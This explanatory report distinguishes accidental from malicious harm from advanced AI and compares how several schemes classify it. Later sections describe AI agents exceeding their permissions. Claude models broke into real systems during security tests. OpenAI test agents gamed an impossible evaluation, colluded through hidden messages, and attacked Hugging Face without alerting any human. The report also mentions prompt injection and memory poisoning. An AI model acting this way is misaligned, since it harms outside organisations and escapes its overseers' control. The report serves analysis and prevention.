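# Accidental and Malicious Misuse of Advanced AI: How the Harms Differ and How Severe They Can Be

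## What accident, misuse and severity mean

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of its work starts by separating harm that someone intended, as when a criminal uses AI to break into a bank's computers, from harm that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian. Both kinds vary in severity. A careless or spiteful instruction can wreck a single machine, and researchers argue over whether AI could cause human extinction, by accident or by design.

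Regulators, AI companies and the businesses that buy from them need terms with fixed meanings to decide which of these harms to guard against and how much to spend on it. The field has not agreed on one set of terms, and some of its best-known documents use the same word with different meanings.

### Advanced AI and AGI

Advanced AI means AI that can do a wide range of demanding tasks. It includes today's strongest systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual tasks. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing.

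Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, require human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult and score it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Google DeepMind uses a higher standard: Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan its safety work around a system as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human thinking is not general.

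The disagreement over how to define AGI matters less for assessing a harm than it might seem. Different severe harms depend on different abilities, as Shah and colleagues point out, so there is no single level of capability at which they all become possible. A system could fall well short of AGI by all of these definitions and still be good enough at breaking into computers to do great damage.

The AI systems that most need assessing in late 2026 are agents, which pursue a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human oversight. In August the AI company Anthropic set a team of its Claude agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The agents ran largely on their own for eleven days. Staff sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and supplied no code except a one-line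 statement of the theorem. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Agents do less well on some other work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of a finished model.

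This unevenness can lead to accidents, because someone who has watched an agent do excellent work for a week has little reason to expect it to fail on a job that looks easier. People also tend to trust automated output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Users therefore have trouble seeing the tool's limits, and this probably causes a good deal of accidental harm.

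### Accidents and the two kinds of misuse

An accident is a harm from AI that no person intended. For example, a hospital's AI scheduling system drops a patient from the list, and she goes untreated for a month.

Accidental misuse is an accident caused by someone who means no harm but uses an AI wrongly or beyond its limits. For example, a father asks a chatbot how much medicine to give his feverish child, types the child's weight in pounds as if it were kilograms, and gives too large a dose.

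Malicious misuse is using an AI with intent to cause harm. For example, a scammer uses AI to clone a young man's voice, then calls his grandmother to ask for bail money.

Every accidental misuse is therefore an accident, but plenty of accidents involve no misuse at all: the patient who vanished from the list had done nothing wrong, and neither had the clerk who relied on it. What separates the father from the swindler is whether he wanted the harm. Whether he acted on purpose does not settle it, since he gave the dose quite deliberately. Nor does breaking a rule amount to malice. An employee who pastes confidential records into a chatbot to get home sooner has knowingly broken a company rule and still wished nobody any ill. (How careless a person may be before "accident" becomes too kind a word is a harder matter, and it belongs with negligence.)

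In ordinary speech, "misuse" covers both careless and hostile use. Someone can misuse a ladder by standing on the top rung or by using it to climb through a neighbour's window. Most papers on AI risk use the word only for hostile use. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and they list it as one of four risk areas, alongside misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Bengio and colleagues mostly write "malicious use", but their glossary describes a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through "malicious misuse" or malfunction, and "malicious" would be redundant there if all misuse were hostile.

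The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that writes widely used standards for AI policy. By contrast, its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) includes "intentional or unintentional misuse" in its explanation of what counts as harm from the use of an AI.

Under the narrower usage, the careless user does not clearly fit any category. The father in the earlier example meant well, so he is not a misuser in the DeepMind sense. He might come under "mistakes", but that area concerns an AI system that does not know its output will do harm, and here the error was his. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system failing to work as its developer or user intended, but the chatbot may have calculated correctly from the number he typed. They discuss automation bias separately, under systemic risks, which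 come from the way AI changes behaviour and institutions.

Official forms can add to the confusion. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's form for reporting AI incidents, which asks how the AI system relates to the event. One possible answer is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which covers both people who trusted the system too much and people who used it to harm someone deliberately. The form also asks for a written explanation, which may separate the two, but a count of that answer alone would not show how many cases were malicious. A reader who sees "misuse" without an adjective should check whose definition applies. In a paper from an AI company, it usually means malicious misuse.

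Misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer intended, also fits neither category well. The resulting harm is an accident by the definition above, because no person wanted it, but "accident" suggests that neither people nor the AI system expected the harm.

### Hazard, incident and risk

Accident and misuse are words for why a harm happens. Assessors also need words for whether it has happened yet. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event or circumstance, or a string of events, in which an AI system causes actual harm, directly or indirectly, through the way people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. They count four groups of harm:

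- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Their definition of an AI hazard is almost the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident, so near misses count as hazards. The chatbot's wrong answer is a hazard if the father doubts the figure and calls a pharmacist, but it becomes an incident if he gives the dose and the child falls ill.

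These definitions are broad. A company that trains a model on copyrighted text may cause an incident before anyone has used the model. Damage to a firm's reputation also counts, as a form of harm to property. The word "plausibly" leaves a lot to judgement too. The OECD intended some latitude because it wanted each country to choose the range of incidents and hazards it would deal with. As a result, the total number of AI incidents is a poor measure of danger unless someone also grades them by severity.

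Risk combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. Severity is the size of the harm alone. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. An explosion there would be more severe, though no more likely.

It is tempting to multiply the two numbers and keep only the product. Suppose that one AI system has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person in a given year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is the same for both:

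1/10 × 1 = 0.1

1/100,000 × 10,000 = 0.1

Yet the two systems need to be handled very differently. The first will probably kill somebody within a decade or so, and its operators can then study the death and change the design. The second will most likely run for a lifetime without a death, so its operators would have almost no evidence about whether the estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right.

Shah and colleagues base their whole approach on this difference. For most risks, they favour releasing a technology in stages and correcting problems as they appear, which they call "observe and mitigate". For harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, they argue that waiting to observe the first case is too dangerous. Their precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. The need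 for different approaches is a good reason to record severity and probability separately, even for someone who plans to multiply them later.

### Source and severity are separate questions

The source of a harm is the reason it happened, and we cannot infer the harm's severity from it. The OECD's reporting form reflects this distinction. Only seven of its 29 items are compulsory, and they include separate entries for the AI system's relation to the event and the event's severity.

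The table below gives an accidental and a malicious cause for each of three harms of very different size. All six cases are illustrations, and some are far more likely than others. The two blackout cases adapt examples from Shah and colleagues.

| Source | Small: one machine breaks | Large: a region loses power | Global: a pandemic spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | An agent that runs a factory misreads a sensor and drives a pump until it burns out. | An agent that runs the grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. | Researchers use AI to alter a virus for a vaccine study, and the virus escapes from the laboratory. |
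| Malicious misuse | A dismissed worker tells the same agent to drive the pump until it burns out. | Attackers use an agent to break into the grid's control computers and shut them down. | A group uses AI to alter a virus and releases it on purpose. |

Within each column, accident and misuse can cause identical damage. The pump has to be replaced either way, but preventing the next loss requires different measures. A better sensor would have prevented the accident but would not have stopped a dismissed worker who still had a password.

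The six combinations of source and severity need not be equally likely. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary and has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. They concede that such harm is rare partly because they set a very high bar for "severe". The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people doing the engineering, and Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques cannot reduce failure rates to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

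The OECD's severity entry combines how large a harm is with whether it has happened. Its choices are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A near miss that could have killed thousands is a "serious hazard" and a broken window is an "incident", so readers can't rank the two by size from the labels alone. A 2026 Delphi study (a survey in which experts revise their answers over several rounds) avoids this problem by rating only size, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

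### What an assessor decides, and in what order

Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to control how much chlorine goes into the supply. The assessor first lists the ways the dose could go wrong, by source. The agent might misread a sensor, which would be an accident. An operator might type a figure in the wrong unit, which would be accidental misuse. An intruder might order an overdose, which would be malicious misuse. The assessor lists each one separately because the answers to later questions will differ.

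Severity is how much harm an event would cause. If a town's water were poisoned, severity would depend on how many people drank it before anyone noticed and how badly it hurt them. OECD's *Name it to tame it* also lists whether a harm is reversible and whether it could recur. It makes sense to assess severity before likelihood, because an assessor who starts with what is likely may never consider the rare event that would poison a town.

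The source of a harm also affects how well its likelihood can be estimated. Tests and maintenance records can give a fair idea of how often sensors fail or operators mistype. They are much less useful for predicting an attack, because an intruder looks for a weak point and chooses when to exploit it.

The choice of safeguards comes last because it depends on the other three answers. A second sensor guards against the misreading, a check on units helps the operator avoid the error, and tighter access controls hinder the intruder. A mechanical limit on the chlorine pump that software cannot override would cap the dose in all three cases.

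## How to tell an accident from deliberate misuse

Before anything has gone wrong, an assessor can list the ways it might. After a harm, an investigator starts from the damage and has to work back to its source. Suppose a transmission line burns out and a city loses power while an AI agent is running the grid. Four questions, asked in order, help to separate the possible causes:

1. Did an AI system contribute to the harm? If not, the case is not an AI harm at all.
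2. Did the user, or anyone else behind the system's actions, intend the harm? If so, it is malicious misuse.
3. If nobody did, did the system know that its developer would not want the act? If so, it is misalignment.
4. If it did not know, was the fault in the system or in how people used it? A fault in the system makes the harm an AI mistake, and a fault in the use makes it accidental misuse. If changing any one party would have made no difference, the source is structural.

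The second question must come before the third. When a criminal persuades a chatbot to write malware, the chatbot may well have learned in training that its developer forbids this. An investigator who started with what the system had learned would classify the case as misalignment and overlook the criminal's role.

A "yes" is enough to assign the main label, but the investigation should continue. Shah and colleagues warn that their four risk areas overlap. In one of their examples, a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would use safeguards against both misuse and misalignment in that case.

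### One burnt-out line, four causes

The simplest case is the blackout example from Shah and colleagues, in which the agent does not know that the line is overdue for maintenance. They call this a mistake, meaning that a short series of outputs directly causes harm that the user did not ask for and the system did not foresee. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a company blog post about the same work, calls this area "accidents", a narrower use of the word than in this report.

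If the line is in good repair and an operator with a grudge orders the agent to overload it until it fails, that is malicious misuse.

In a case of misalignment, nobody gives such an order. The agent has the line's correct limit in its data and instructions never to exceed it, but it exceeds the limit anyway because its training rewarded it for delivering cheap power. Dragan and colleagues give an everyday example in which someone asks an AI to book cinema tickets and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken.

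Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. For example, six rival companies might each have an agent that sells electricity over the same line, with none of them controlling the total load. Over a year the agents push the line closer to its limit, because any company that holds back loses the sale to the other five. One hot afternoon the line burns out. If there were only two companies, one agent's restraint might have saved the line, and the case would no longer fit the definition.

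Shah and colleagues also describe structural causes as slow enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. A mistake happens too quickly for the wider circumstances to change much. If the six agents had overloaded the line within a second of each other, the case would meet the definition's condition about single parties but not its condition about time.

### Did an AI contribute?

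The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has classified cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. CSET's definition of an AI harm, given in the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, has four elements: someone or something that suffered, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The OECD's definition of an incident also allows an indirect link, so a blackout that an AI system caused indirectly could count under the OECD's definition but not CSET's.

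Linking the AI's action to the harm is usually the hard part. The control room's log may show that the agent raised the load at 14:02 and the line failed at 14:05, but a falling tree could have brought the line down at the same moment. An engineer has to check whether that load was enough to burn out the line. The AI's role can also be missing from the log. CSET's coding separates systems that act with no human watching, systems that a human watches and can override, and systems that only suggest an action for a human to approve. With the last kind, the log may record only a human operator's command, and the investigator has to find out who or what proposed it.

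When an agent harms an outside organisation, the evidence is also split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the agent's actions and network traffic but not the customer account behind them. The host has logs for each account but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agents they were. It found out only when its investigation and OpenAI's came together.

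Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker where the agent will read it, such as an odd reference code in a support message. The model's host then searches its logs for that code within a narrow period. A malicious operator could remove strange codes before the model reads them, so in those cases the marker is something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The method requires a host that keeps logs, and it does not work for agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

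### Did anyone intend the harm?

Investigators usually begin with the instructions that people gave the system, but these are less conclusive than they look. "Raise line 12 to 130% of its limit" could come from a saboteur, or from an engineer who is trying to keep a hospital supplied and believes the line can carry that load for ten minutes. The evidence that distinguishes the two is mostly outside the instruction, such as whether the operator had seen a warning about the line, whether she switched off an alarm first, and what she told her colleagues. Attackers also lie to the systems they use, and can describe an order to cause a blackout as a safety drill.

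The user may not be the person who intended the harm. An agent that browses the web can come across a page with hidden instructions and start sending out its owner's data. Chocron and colleagues class this as unintentional harm because they go by the intent of the operator who deployed the agent. But someone wrote those instructions deliberately. Under this report's definition of malicious misuse, a person who hijacks someone else's agent to do harm has misused it, and the agent's owner is a victim.

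Planted text can also sit in an agent's memory for a long time before it has any effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which poisoned memory was mistaken for misalignment in the model. An investigator who has only the agent's final output would probably make the same error. To find the attacker, she needs a record of what the agent retrieved from memory, which documents it read and what authority each had.

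Sometimes the developer intended the harm as well. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study of more than 200 incidents, separates misuse from "harm by design", where someone builds a system for a harmful purpose. Its examples include autonomous weapons, which armed forces may use lawfully, and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Hoffmann notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a criminal misused an ordinary model or used one built for the crime.

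Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness between the extremes. When a case is unclear, she assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This default is reasonable because an accusation of malice should require evidence, but it also means that a well-hidden attack will be classified as an accident.

### Did the system know?

Shah and colleagues give "know" a broad technical meaning. In their account, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings.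 Their example is an AI that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not said so. A maintenance backlog that nobody told the agent about is also extrinsic.

This sense of "know" is much wider than the everyday one. It covers a lending model that turns down minority applicants because of a bias learned in training, though few people would say the model knew it was doing wrong. It might even cover a grid agent that had the maintenance records but had learned in training to ignore them. Two investigators could agree on every fact about that blackout and still disagree over whether to call it a mistake or misalignment, so anyone who reports misalignment should say which sense of "know" they are using.

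The first evidence to check is the agent's instructions. If they clearly banned exceeding the line's limit, it is hard to claim ignorance. The second is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, although Anthropic learned in 2026 that this reasoning can be badly misleading.

Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security exercises. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.) The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, which supported this view. In September, Anthropic changed its view and concluded that the models had been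 reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on. It also admitted that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

The new verdict came from several kinds of test. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library:

- Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs at only about 1% of its steps.
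- They paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model about its situation. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note.
- They edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, then let the model continue from there. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
- They examined the model's internal activity, which suggested, though only weakly, that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

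Anthropic acknowledges that these methods have weaknesses. The model's answers changed with the wording of the question. An edited record differs from the original situation, and the model may simply continue misconduct that the record already contains. The tools that turn internal activity into words can produce made-up details. The company also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The case therefore fits DeepMind's broad sense of "know" better than the everyday one.

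Anyone who classified the case from the early reports would have reached the July conclusion. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 1 September, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments.

Investigators can rate their confidence about who acted separately from their confidence about why. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) do this for 16 entries covering recent incidents and experiments. They have high confidence that an AI agent acted in 13 of the entries, but high confidence in the explanation for only one, a set of economic experiments on pricing. They treat a model's written reasoning as an account of what it did and look for other evidence to support it.

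### Was the fault in the system or in its use?

If nobody wanted the harm and the system did not predict it, the investigator still has to find out what went wrong. *CSETv0*, CSET's earlier coding scheme in the AI Incident Database, lists three kinds of AI system failure. In a specification failure, the system's behaviour does not match what its designer or operator really wanted. In a robustness failure, the system operates unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

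A simple test is to give the system the same input again. In the case of the father who mixed up pounds and kilograms, if the chatbot gave the correct dose for the number he typed, that would suggest the error was his. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its developer may have updated it since, so one correct answer is weak evidence.

The instructions and warnings the user was given matter as much as what he typed. If the chatbot had asked for "weight" without naming a unit, its designers would share the blame. A warning on page 40 of a manual does not show that anybody read it. The company also has an interest in blaming the user. Investigators therefore need to see the screen that the user saw and, ideally, to learn how often other people make the same mistake.

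The AI system and the people using it are often both at fault in an accident. Hoffmann separates AI failures from failures of human oversight, where people and machine fail as a team, and from "integration harm", where using a system in a particular setting has unintended harmful consequences. She adds that a model can perform poorly and be poorly overseen at the same time. Shah and colleagues describe a hospital where doctors share important information in conversation, so an AI that sees only the digital records makes a poor decision. The harm would be accidental misuse if the developer had warned the hospital about this limit, but the system would be at fault if the information was in the records and the AI misread it.

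In the grid example, too, the agent may have had no information about the overdue maintenance because the power company never connected it to the maintenance records, although the developer had said that it must. If so, the company used the agent beyond its limits.

The investigator can test for a structural cause by changing one party at a time, in a simulation or on paper, and checking whether the line still burns out. With six competing companies, she would need data from all six, and they have commercial reasons not to share it.

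### What the existing schemes record

Shah and colleagues group risks by who the adversary is, if there is one, because each group needs different safeguards. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary and happen because the world is complicated. Structural risks come from incentives and culture.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, take a different approach. Their database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), draws 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and codes them by three causes:

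- entity: whether a human or an AI makes the decision that causes the risk
- intent: whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal
- timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment

Each cause also has an "other" category for unclear or mixed cases. The coders classify each risk as the original authors presented it and do not try to infer intent. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, software applies the same categories to real incidents.

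CSET's earlier coding includes a field for the "probable level of intent". According to the AI Incident Database, coders choose "deliberate or expected" when it is at least highly likely that the system acted more or less as expected by at least one party responsible for it. They choose "accident" when it is at least highly likely that the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "unclear" when the evidence is thin or contradictory.

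The table applies these definitions to the burnt-out line. The labels are illustrations, and a coder could dispute some of them.

| Why the line burnt out | DeepMind's area | MIT's entity and intent | CSET's level of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know about overdue maintenance | Mistake | AI, unintentional | Accident |
| An operator with a grudge ordered it | Misuse | Human, intentional | Deliberate or expected |
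| The agent knowingly broke its instructions | Misalignment | AI, intentional | Accident |
| Six companies' agents competed for the line | Structural risk | Other, unintentional | Deliberate or expected |

In the CSET column, the agent that knowingly broke its instructions counts as an accident, because the people responsible for it did not expect it to. The six competing agents count as "deliberate or expected", because each did roughly what its owner expected, although nobody wanted a blackout. The label depends on whether the system behaved as expected, so "deliberate or expected" does not imply malice. CSET's coding usefully sets a standard of proof and lets coders say that the evidence falls short of it, an option that DeepMind's areas lack.

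Of the three schemes, only DeepMind's has a separate area for structural risks. Its areas also take account of what the developer wanted, but neither a careless user nor a harmful system that works as its developer intended clearly fits any of them. MIT's coding classifies the careless user as "human, unintentional", and its timing category separates flaws that arise before release from trouble that starts afterwards. But it does not record which human was responsible, so a malicious developer and a malicious user get the same code. It also classifies expected harm as intentional even if nobody wanted it. If a company foresaw a few injuries from its delivery robots and released them anyway, those injuries would be coded as "intentional", the same as if a person had used a robot to run someone over.

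An investigator who records the answers to the four questions, with the evidence for each, can work out most of these labels later. Recovering the answers and evidence from a one-word label is much harder, because the label doesn't show whether the person who assigned it had read the agent's logs or only a news story.

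## Negligence, competition and AI systems that act against instructions

Malicious misuse differs from an accident in that someone intended the harm. By that test, harm is technically accidental when people knew they were taking a risk but meant no harm, when competition pushed several of them towards the same risk, or when an AI system acted against its instructions. But calling these cases accidents does little to help people prevent similar ones.

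### Pressure behind an accident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the labels "accident" and "misuse" draw attention to the last step before a harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system malfunctioning. The obvious remedies then target that step, such as punishing the culprit or hiring more careful engineers. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and in many situations changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

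A technology can make war more likely or more widespread while working exactly as intended. Some historians hold that Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments in 1914 to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear strategy. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They offer this as an illustration and say its plausibility remains to be seen.

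Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona hit and killed a woman crossing the road. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched that braking off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report in 2019 gave the immediate cause as the human safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing causes.

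This crash would count as an AI mistake under the four questions used for the burnt-out power line. Nobody intended it, the car did not knowingly act against Uber's instructions, and the system was faulty as Uber had configured it. But an assessor who recorded only "AI mistake" might recommend better sensors, which would not have saved the woman.

The crash does not quite fit "structural" in Shah and colleagues' strict sense either, because Uber could have prevented it on its own by leaving the brake on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could reply that another team under the same pressure would have made the same choice, which is plausible, but one crash is not enough evidence for it. It seems better to record the pressure as a contributing cause and keep "structural" for cases that meet the strict definition.

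Competitive pressure still matters for prevention. Within one country, a regulator can require every company to keep its emergency brakes enabled, so that none loses by being careful, but no authority can do the same for rival governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

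### When "accident" sounds too innocent

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to calling harm an accident when someone knowingly risked it, as an engineer does by switching off a brake. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology that can do large harm to outsiders. Calling the resulting harm an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who knew better or should have.

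Krueger thinks "misuse" is the wrong word for a different reason. It suggests a villain who set out to do harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. The typical culprit, in Krueger's view, is someone selfish enough to accept some risk to everybody for a large personal gain.

Several AI safety researchers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident." Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied under Krueger's post that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural," by contrast, sounded as if nobody in particular had done wrong. John Wentworth said he usually associated "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes cited the presidential commission on the 1979 "accident" at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame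 in its report on the American nuclear power station's partial meltdown.

Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point but worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. Another commenter proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who did not feel reckless would decide the warning was not about them.

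Byrnes also defended the distinction between accident and misuse. He said that many newcomers who hear a warning that AI could kill everyone assume it must be about someone who wants that to happen, so they need a word for the case in which the people who switched the system on did not want it. But he came to agree with Krueger that some cases fit neither category. In his example, the generals on each side of a war tell an AGI to win, and the two systems together kill everyone. The generals intended some deaths, but far fewer than the systems caused.

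Much of this argument is about what the word "accident" implies, and it largely disappears if the word means only that no person intended the harm. Blame then needs a separate entry in the record. The hospital scheduling system that dropped a patient could be an accident with very different entries:

- The vendor tested the system properly and could not reasonably have found the fault. Nobody is to blame.
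- The vendor skipped a routine test that would have found it. That is negligence.
- A manager read a warning that the system sometimes drops patients, and kept using it because a replacement was expensive. That is recklessness.

A harder case is a manager who knows that the system will drop about one patient a month and decides to accept this. Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or merely that they could predict it, and the answer determines how this harm is classified. Under this report's definitions it is an accident, because the manager does not want anyone to go untreated, though few people would call it one in ordinary speech. An assessor should record that the manager foresaw and accepted the harm, with the evidence for what the manager knew and when.

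### Asking who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from responsibility instead. Their title stands for a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI. They ask whose actions lead to a risk, whether those people act as one, and whether they act deliberately. The answers give six types:

1. Many parties create the technology between them, so no one is uniquely accountable for the harm.
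2. An AI has a much bigger effect than its creators expected, for example because it escapes from a laboratory.
3. Creators expect a big effect and hope it will be good, but it turns out worse than they expected.
4. Creators knowingly let an AI do widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Critch and Russell call this wilful indifference.
5. Criminals create or use AI to do harm.
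6. States use AI to do harm, in war or in law enforcement.

The fourth type is the one Krueger found missing. It covers people who don't want the harm but can't claim that it surprised them, and separates them from people who made an honest error. The second and third types also separate two kinds of surprise that "accident" lumps together. One is a research prototype that nobody expected to leave the building, which calls for better containment, and the other is a popular product with bad effects, which calls for better study of those effects before release.

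Wilful indifference is hard to establish from outside because the evidence is usually in a company's emails and test results. *TASRA* also concerns harm to whole societies, so anyone applying it to a single crash or hospital has to adapt it. None of its six types depends on what the AI system knew or was trying to do. That omission hardly matters for an ordinary product, but it became a serious gap in 2026, when AI agents broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking.

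### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

To decide which safeguards a model needs before release, AI companies test whether it can break into computers. The model has to retrieve a secret piece of text from a practice target. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such a test on several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness in its practice target and warned that any other approach would fail.

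Many of the tasks were impossible on those terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, examined what followed (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model.

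Most of the attackers wanted to find out about an automated scorer and had little interest in Hugging Face itself. They had already worked out how to produce the secret text for any task, but believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in finding out about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained the text, so the attack did not improve their scores.

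Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and carried on because its own task seemed impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for data access, although it had helped with the attack in other ways. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

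The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It realised this on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

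OpenAI had missed several chances to find out earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared software store. The security staff who repaired it did not realise what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The company already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later ran the current version of that software on the records and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

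The company called the episode a "warning shot" and said some of the early signs should have led to a quicker response. In November, California sued the company, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

### The Anthropic and UK cases

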